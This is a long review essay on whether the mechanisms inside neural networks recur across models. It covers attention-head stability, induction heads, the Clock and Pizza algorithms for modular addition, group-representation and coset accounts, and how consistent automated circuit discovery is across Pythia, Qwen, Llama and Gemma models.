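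Bali and colleagues found that the stability of attention heads drops sharply as texts lengthen from 5 to 50 tokens. They think longer texts leave more room for heads to differ. Some of the drop may instead come from how stability is calculated, because all heads look alike on short texts.

Idle heads can also inflate the similarity score. The researchers' model settings add a start token to each text by default, and idle heads often attend to it. If two heads attend to the start token from 18 of a text's 20 tokens, and to completely different words from the other two, their similarity is still 18/20, or 0.9, even though those two tokens may be the only ones for which either head does anything useful.

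A head is also easier to match if all the heads in its layer are alike. Bali and colleagues report that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are more distinct. The dip in the middle layers could therefore partly reflect how varied the heads are within each model, rather than how much they change between seeds. Having more heads per layer also makes a good match more likely. Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this problem for neurons by subtracting the best correlation with a random mixture of neurons. Subtracting a similar baseline for heads would show how much of the dip remains.

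The benefit of weight decay might also have a less interesting explanation. Smaller query weights tend to spread attention more evenly, and two heads that spread their attention evenly have similar tables even if their functions differ. Checking whether stability still improves among heads with equally concentrated attention would test this.

The table shows where a head gets its information but not which information it passes on. Two heads can both attend to the previous token while one copies the token's identity and the other copies its part of speech. A low score can also mislead, because two heads in one model may share a task that a single head performs in a model trained from another seed.

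### How an induction head works

Induction heads are the best evidence that some kinds of head recur. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next token. It can do this because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has added information about "Ada" to the residual stream at "Lovelace", and the induction head's query matches keys that carry this information. Barez and colleagues note that these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a small two-layer model.

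*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by a test that works on any model. The researchers feed the model a random sequence of tokens and then the same sequence again. An induction head must attend from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time, and must raise the probability that this token comes next. Because the sequence is random, the model can't rely on familiar phrases. The definition doesn't depend on a head's layer or number, so it applies equally to a model retrained from a new seed.

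Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers of different sizes through training. Induction heads appeared in models of every size with at least two layers, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and never in one-layer models. The models with induction heads got better at using context at the same time. The researchers measured this as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a logarithmic unit of error, but hardly rose in one-layer models.

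The two changes might have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. To test this, the researchers modified the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key. A head could then find "the token after Ada" without help from an earlier layer. With this modification, one-layer models also became much better at using context, and models with two or more layers improved earlier than before.

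Ablations are stronger evidence. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, but *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. These models had to predict artificial token sequences from patterns earlier in the text. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

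In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why models usually have several induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. That claim is much less secure, because Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that other heads are responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples.

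### Why induction heads keep forming

Language models are trained to predict the next token, and text is full of repetition. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training set of 41.7 billion tokens in which a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens by copying from an earlier matching passage. A head that does this for any token therefore improves a large share of the model's predictions. Copying is also an easy solution for a transformer, since it needs only two heads in different layers. Trott makes a similar argument and adds that the function concerns tokens themselves, not a category people devised, such as "noun phrase".

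If induction heads form because copying is useful, they should not form when it isn't. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training models on passages selected for how often they repeated a pair of tokens. The more passages contained a repeat, the stronger the induction heads became. When only 30% of passages did, no induction heads formed. Nor did any form when the researchers cut the text into passages of 16 tokens or fewer, which leave little room for repetition. The architecture therefore makes induction heads possible, but whether they form depends on the data.

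The same study explains much of the agreement in timing. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes (B, the number of passages in each training step) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens in each passage). They found that the number of steps before induction heads start to form is roughly

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages, it gives about 780 steps, or 407 million tokens. The formula leaves out model size because size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers repeated six of the combinations with two more seeds, and the timing varied little.

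An onset of "2 billion tokens" therefore does not hold for all language models. The four Pythia sizes that Trott compared all train on about 2 million tokens per step, so their previous-token heads may have emerged together partly because the models share a training recipe. A researcher who knows a new model's batch and context size can estimate when its induction heads will form, but still has to run the repeated-sequence test to identify them.

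## Small networks that learn modular arithmetic

Researchers can write out nearly all of the computation that a very small network learns for a simple kind of arithmetic, whereas in a language model they can describe only fragments, such as attention heads and neurons. With small networks, they can therefore ask whether two that give the same correct answers calculate them in the same way.

The usual task is addition modulo p: adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks add modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs. Much later in training, it also began to get nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have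 learned a general method.

### Adding angles

The method treats numbers as angles. For each number a, the network's embedding (the table that turns an input token into a vector) holds the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the angles go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. The attention heads and neurons combine the values for a and b to get the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum, using identities such as

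cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

The network then gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest one. With a single frequency, the logit is

logit(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

When p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, each step round the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for 1. The network computes the cosine of this sum using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The cosines are −0.90 and −0.22 and the sines are 0.43 and −0.97, which gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, the cosine of 51.4°. The table shows the logits for every answer, for both k = 1 and k = 2.

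| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but adding them increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Using both matters more when p is large. Modulo 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost tying with the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

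The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Removing any one of these from the output raised the prediction error considerably, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%.

### Every seed has its own frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from other seeds. All of them used the same method, but with different frequencies.

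| Network | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

There are 56 possible frequencies, since k and 113 − k give the same wave. The five networks use 17 of them, and only 31, 42 and 52 appear in two networks. Random draws of the same sizes would produce about three such repeats on average, so knowing one network's frequencies doesn't seem to help predict another's.

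A symmetry of the task explains why. If we relabel every number by multiplying it by 3, modulo 113, addition still works, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but a wave with frequency 14 in the new labels has frequency 42 in the old ones. Because 113 is prime, a relabelling of this kind can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so the task doesn't favour any of them. The choice of frequency is therefore as arbitrary as a neuron's index, even though "frequency 14" means the same thing in every network.

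All five networks had memorised the training data after about 1,400 passes through it, but they switched to the general method at different times. In Pythia, by contrast, previous-token heads emerged at about the same time in every seed.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method. They called the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both begin with numbers arranged on a circle. In the Pizza, the network averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle:

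midpoint = cos(πk(a − b)/p) · (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

The pair in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum a + b. The factor in front determines how far along that direction the midpoint lies, and a negative value puts it on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to work out which line a midpoint is closest to. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logit is roughly

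logit(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor makes the correct answer's logit higher for some pairs than for others. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. The Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for all four, while the Pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, in that order. The logit is lowest for pairs on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre whatever their sum.

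Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on a − b to recognise the Pizza algorithm in a network whose attention they had fixed to weight all tokens equally. After they reduced that network's embedding to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy was only 32.8% with one circle but 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention showed no dependence on a − b and scored 100% with three circles.

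The Clock requires the network to multiply values for a by values for b. Attention can do this, since it multiplies what it reads from a token by a weight that depends on the tokens. The Pizza needs only addition and absolute values. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention ranging from fixed to ordinary. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to use it. Networks near the boundary may use the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others.

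Zhong and colleagues applied this classification only to networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of their deeper ones met that standard. Many of the others were just as accurate, and some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues did not determine how these networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That matches what researchers have reported, but the regularity may not hold for most networks that can do the task.

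### From addition to shuffling cards

Addition modulo p is one example of what mathematicians call a group, a set whose members can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, since one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix R(a) to each member a so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two members. The network would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each answer c with

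logit(c) = trace(R(a) · R(b) · R(c)⁻¹)

The trace, which is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, is largest when the product is the identity matrix, and this happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the Clock is a special case, with one representation for each frequency.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. They also trained one architecture on the five-card shuffles with 50 seeds to see which representations the networks learned. Most commonly, a network learned two, typically the sign representation, whose 1 × 1 matrices record only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Other networks learned different representations,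 or more of them, but none learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. Relabelling the shuffles can't turn a 1 × 1 matrix into a 4 × 4 one, so here training can favour some representations over others.

These results led Chughtai and colleagues to distinguish strong universality from weak, much as Barez and colleagues do. They define strong universality as the claim that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, and weak universality as the claim that the models share only underlying principles. They took their results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. On this view, someone who has fully understood one network knows which circuits to look for in the next, but still has to find out which of those circuits it has.

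### Another explanation of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment for shuffles of five and six cards in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons respond to cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move a given card to a given position.

A neuron can test whether two successive shuffles of five cards move the top card to the bottom. The first shuffle moves the top card to some position, and the second moves the card at some position to the bottom. If the two positions are the same, the top card ends up at the bottom. The neuron gives positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the second shuffle's value from the first's. If both positions are 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron does not fire. If they are 2 and 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the neuron fires,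 which rules out the bottom as the top card's final position. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those cases. Testing all 25 combinations of starting and final position is enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

Much of the evidence for Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm also fits this account, which involves no matrix multiplication. The neuron's values depend only on where one card goes, and they sum to zero. Any such set of values is a weighted sum of entries in the standard representation's matrices. A network made of these neurons would therefore appear to have learned the standard representation.

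The activations don't show which algorithm the network uses either. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the matrices for the two separate shuffles explained 77% of the variance in the neurons associated with the standard representation, and the matrix for the combined shuffle explained 11%. The corresponding figures for the card-testing neuron described above are 78% and 12%. Chughtai and colleagues also showed that removing the 11% made the network worse than guessing, but removing the corresponding part of a coset network would also ruin its performance, because that part carries the information about where the card ends up. Their ablations therefore confirmed a prediction that both algorithms make.

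### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) side with Stander and colleagues and argue that all these solutions to modular addition are versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number in both lists.

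A prime modulus has no factors to divide by, but waves can narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table of logits for 3 + 5 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1, the correct answer, is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. In this description, the Clock and the Pizza differ only in how they compute the waves.

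The theory makes a testable prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n, the right answer has at least an even chance of beating every other answer by a fraction δ of the highest possible logit, provided that

m > 2 ln n / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.1, this gives four frequencies for n = 113 and only eight for a modulus a hundred times larger. The five networks of Nanda and colleagues used between three and five, and McCracken and colleagues found that the number grew roughly with the logarithm of n. They don't know why a network with one hidden layer and no trained embedding is an exception and learns all of the roughly n/2 frequencies.

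McCracken and colleagues tested networks with up to four layers and found that they could usually replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. This is good evidence that the neurons compute waves. The claim about approximate cosets adds less, because the definition allows sets of almost any size, and any neuron with a wave-like response will be active on such a set. They conjecture that the same description covers all groups, but they tested it only on modular addition and relied on work by Stander and colleagues for permutations.

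A later paper by largely the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and claims that the Clock doesn't occur naturally at all. The team downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a flat disc, as expected for a Pizza network, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when a was close to b. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. An architecture that keeps the embeddings of a and b separate produced a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) instead, but the researchers point out that the disc is a flattened torus.

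This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network start the calculation in much the same way, but Zhong and colleagues based their distinction mainly on the logits. They scored networks from 0, where the right answer's logit depends entirely on a − b, to 1, where it doesn't depend on a − b at all. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. A shared disc early on doesn't remove that difference. The remaining 1% of variance could also matter, just as the networks trained on shuffles depended on 11% of theirs. A direct test would be to remove everything outside the disc from a Clock network and check whether its logits start to depend on a − b.

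### How much detail a question needs

Whether two of these networks count as the same depends on how closely one describes them, and how much detail is needed depends on what one wants to predict. For example, one might want to predict which sums a Pizza network will get wrong if damage leaves it with a single circle. From McCracken and colleagues' description, one can predict only that losing frequencies makes wrong answers harder to reject. If one also knows that the network uses the Pizza, one can predict that errors will be most likely for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Identifying those numbers requires knowing the frequency. In Zhong and colleagues' network, numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite on the circle with frequency 17, while numbers that differ by 10 are nearly opposite on the circle with frequency 3. A retrained network would probably have other frequencies,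 so different pairs would be prone to errors.

### What carries over to large models

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for interpretability. Researchers can test every possible input, and they know from mathematics the complete list of frequencies or representations to look for. Nobody has such a list for the features a language model might use to recognise sarcasm. These networks also perform only one task, whereas Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Their networks learned the general method only with weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, so other training methods might produce less tidy mechanisms.

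The use of waves extends beyond the original architecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images of the answers. But that model had also been trained on modular addition, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) acknowledges that it is still hard to fully explain how large language models do even this task.

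The small networks are most useful as counterexamples, because they show that networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can learn different internal features. They can't show how often large models differ in this way. It is also hard to establish that two networks use the same method. Stander et al. and Chughtai et al. had access to every weight and every possible input, and still disagreed about what the networks were doing.

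## Task circuits across language models of different sizes and families

Copying a repeated sequence takes only two kinds of attention head, but most of what a language model does takes many more components. These larger circuits are harder to compare across models than single heads, because the circuit researchers find depends on their search method as well as on the model.

### How researchers find a circuit

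The best-known example is indirect-object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers pair this prompt with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". They measure the model's preference as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

They then treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge joins two nodes if the earlier one's output feeds into the later one through the residual stream. Pythia-160M has 11,467 edges. To test an edge, the researchers run the model on the original prompt but replace the value passed along that edge with the value from the corrupted prompt. Suppose the preference for "Mary" is normally 3.0. If it falls to 1.8 when they corrupt one edge and to 2.99 when they corrupt another,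 they keep the first edge and discard the second.

The edges researchers keep form the circuit. To check it, they corrupt all the other edges at once. If the preference falls from 3.0 to 2.4, the circuit accounts for 2.4/3.0, or 80%, of the model's performance.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022, largely by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the edges and removes each one that barely affects the output. All the heads it recovered for this task were in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, much as attribution patching does for neurons. One common method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted input and the original.

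### One algorithm, changing heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pythia-160M identifies the indirect object in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this on to name-mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads help by making the repeated name less likely, whereas in GPT-2 Small they make performance worse.

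The researchers looked for circuits for this and three other simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints from 300 billion tokens of training. Name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of every size that learned the task. But individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 9 of layer 5 lost its role as a successor head (one that maps an item in a sequence to the next, such as "Thursday" to "Friday"), while head 0 of layer 11 took on more of that role. The model's performance stayed roughly the same.

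To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected type of head:

share = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step)

If cutting the S-inhibition heads off from the name movers lowers the preference for "Mary" by 1.2, and cutting off all earlier heads lowers it by 2.0, the S-inhibition heads' share of the effect is 60%. Shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. They stayed fairly stable through training and were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

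This is good evidence that the main steps recur, although with a share of 50%, the rest could differ considerably. For example, Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate-token heads, while the larger models do. Larger models tend to have larger circuits, so components can't all correspond one to one across model sizes. All the models belong to one family with the same training data and a similar architecture. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

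### Comparing numbers in three families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared circuits both within and across families. They gave six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and corrupted each prompt by swapping the two numbers. All six models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers ran each model on the corrupted prompt, inserted one component's activity from the original prompt, and calculated

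score = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

where each term is a logit. If the logit for "Yes" is 1 on the corrupted prompt, 6 on the original and 2 after patching, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. The table shows the heads that stood out in each model, with depth as the layer number divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | Layer 17, heads 1 and 11 | 61% |
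| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 24, heads 5 and 7 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | Layer 22, head 5 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layer 18, head 5 | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Layer 15, head 4 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Layer 25, head 8 | 60% |

The four Qwen models worked in much the same way. About two-thirds of the way through each model, one or two heads wrote a signal that separated "Yes" prompts from "No" prompts and was not visible in their layer's input. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding or subtracting this signal often reversed the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, a single head a few layers earlier fed the two heads that wrote the signal, and those two heads influenced neurons that favoured "Yes" or "No".

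In Llama and Gemma, the information emerged much earlier and was spread over more components. Size is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B is nearly as large as Llama-3-8B and resembles the smaller Qwen models. But the study includes only one Llama model and one Gemma model, both instruction-tuned. The claim that the signal first appears at a particular layer is less secure than the patching results, because Bhardia and colleagues looked for the signal only along the two directions in which activations vary most and would have missed it in any other direction.

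In other comparisons, circuit similarity follows model family less closely. *A Implies B* (2024) found heads with the same four roles in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on a logic task, but treats the resemblance as preliminary. *Towards Universality* found induction circuits in Mamba with a structure analogous to those in transformers, although the two architectures are quite different. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined how a hint in a prompt changes a model's answer. In Llama, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-7B, some heads mostly attended to the hinted answer and others had a strong effect on the model's choice, though their index numbers differed. Models in the same family can also have different circuits, since Qwen-14B had no heads that met the criterion for the first kind and its mechanism was much more spread out.

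Architecture may explain some of the differences. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that circuits are concentrated in fewer components in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, and attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. The two families also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B also use grouped-query attention, so it can't explain why they compare numbers differently from Qwen.

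To separate these influences, researchers need models that differ in one respect at a time. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab describe a model with 1.7 billion parameters and variants that differ only in their initial weights, the order of their data or the subset of data they were trained on. The variants' predictions differed but became more similar during training. This doesn't show that the variants compute their predictions in similar ways, since the small networks trained on modular addition gave the same answers using different frequencies. Variants like these would be ideal for a study of circuits.

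### Two maps of the same model

All these comparisons assume that a difference between the circuits found reflects a difference between the models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how closely circuits found in the same model agree. They used EAP-IG and related methods on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. From each set of prompts, they drew 100 random samples of the same size with replacement, then searched for a circuit with each sample.

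Two circuits from the same model had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.56 when the prompts were redrawn from the same set. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. This is surprising, because new prompts should vary at least as much as redrawn ones. The figure for paraphrases leaves out one of the three tasks, so it isn't fully comparable.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. The researchers measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on individual indirect-object prompts. An edge's effect often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average, so the same edge can matter much more for one sentence than for another. With a gradient-based estimate of the effect, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

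Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model. For indirect-object identification, one configuration's circuit and the median circuit had 14 distinct edges between them and shared one. However, the seven circuits had only 3 to 12 edges each, and their predictions differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. None of them explained the model's behaviour well, so the differences between them are weak evidence of how much good explanations would vary.

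In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in much better circuits. They asked whether models use different circuits for rare and common words when copying a word from an earlier sequence. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with five sets of words, four from separate frequency bands and one mixed. Repeating this three times with new prompts gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

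| Model | Overlap, same set of words | Overlap, different sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare and common words overlapped by 0.366, but two circuits for words of the same frequency overlapped by only 0.385. The low overlap between rare and common words is therefore not strong evidence that the model handles them differently. The differences between same-frequency and mixed-frequency overlaps are statistically reliable, but they are tiny compared with how much the search's results disagree even when word frequency is the same.

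Makou and colleagues then tested whether these small differences matter. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found only for one frequency band. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band, depending on the model. Circuits also performed about equally well on prompts from another repetition. To check their method, the researchers trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that a model contains many overlapping sets of edges that can perform the task, and that each search returns one of them.

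Chance could explain one of their supporting results. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases. The circuits' average accuracy in these models ranged from 88% to 96%. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 88% of the time would match by chance in about 79% of cases (0.88² + 0.12²), and two that are each right 96% of the time would match in about 92%. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of one model and one task, corrected for chance agreement and found a score of just 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also found that circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, so the search does find something real. The experiment with added edges remains good evidence that circuits are partly interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they fail on the same prompts.

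### When the method matters more than the task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks included addition, indirect-object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of heads and feed-forward blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

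The researchers mapped circuits with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a different backward calculation. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If one laboratory mapped addition with EAP-IG and another used RelP, their circuits would probably be less alike than EAP-IG circuits for addition and science questions.

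The task circuits overlap so much partly because the models use some components for nearly every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were feed-forward blocks. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. These neuron circuits were specific to the task but varied greatly from prompt to prompt, as only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt belonged to the task's overall circuit.

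Two models' addition circuits might therefore overlap heavily only because both contain these general-purpose blocks. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat Li and Subramani's comparison between tasks across models, and check whether one model's addition circuit resembles the other's addition circuit more than it resembles the other's circuit for science questions.

Some circuits generalize well to new prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit on new kinds of prompt, including some on which the original algorithm should fail. The model reused all the circuit's components and only added some input edges. This circuit is among the most thoroughly studied in any language model, so it may not be typical of circuits found by automated search.

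### A control for comparing two models

To tell a difference between models from noise in the search, researchers need at least two maps of each model, made with different prompts but the same method and settings. Neuroscientists scan one person twice for the same reason. For models A and B, the comparison is

gap = average overlap within a model − average overlap between models

The first term averages the overlap between two maps of A and the overlap between two maps of B. The second averages the overlap of each map of A with each map of B. The figures in this table are invented.

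| | Two maps of A | Two maps of B | A with B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of models | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Second pair of models | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The overlap between models is 0.43 in both rows, which means 60 shared edges for circuits of 100 edges each. A researcher with only one map of each model would draw the same conclusion about both pairs. The repeated maps show that the first pair of models differ no more than two maps of the same model do. The second pair differ by more than that, and only this extra difference is evidence that the instances differ.

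Noisy maps can hide a real difference, so two models may differ even when no gap appears. Makou and colleagues calculated that detecting gaps as small as theirs takes two to five maps per condition. A gap also doesn't prove that two models use different algorithms. The gaps between frequency bands were real but made little difference to what the circuits could do, and Pythia-160M kept its algorithm for identifying indirect objects while individual heads changed roles.

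Unless one model descends from the other, researchers also have to match components before calculating the overlap. If they pair each component in A with the most similar one in B, they should match the two maps of A in the same way, ignoring the index numbers, so that any advantage from picking the best match is the same in both comparisons. Without shared index numbers, researchers also can't use the most convincing test of whether two circuits are interchangeable, which is to add edges from one circuit to the other. Makou and colleagues could do this only because both circuits were in the same model.

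Bhardia and colleagues ran a partial version of this control in their number-comparison study. They repeated their patching in Qwen2.5-3B with numbers of two, four and eight digits, and layer 24 stood out each time. This makes it less likely that the pattern in the Qwen models comes from the particular prompts they used. Repeating the patching this way in Llama and Gemma would show whether their more scattered results are equally stable.

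### Mapping every model again

One objection is that if software can find circuits automatically, researchers could map the circuits in every new model without asking which findings carry over. Trott replies, in part, that a theory of what models share gives researchers a vocabulary for describing those circuits.

That vocabulary is useful because ACDC automates only the search for a circuit's edges, and researchers must still work out what the components do. Tigges and colleagues had to find name-mover heads again in each Pythia model, but they knew what to look for because earlier researchers had described such heads in GPT-2 Small and devised a test for them.

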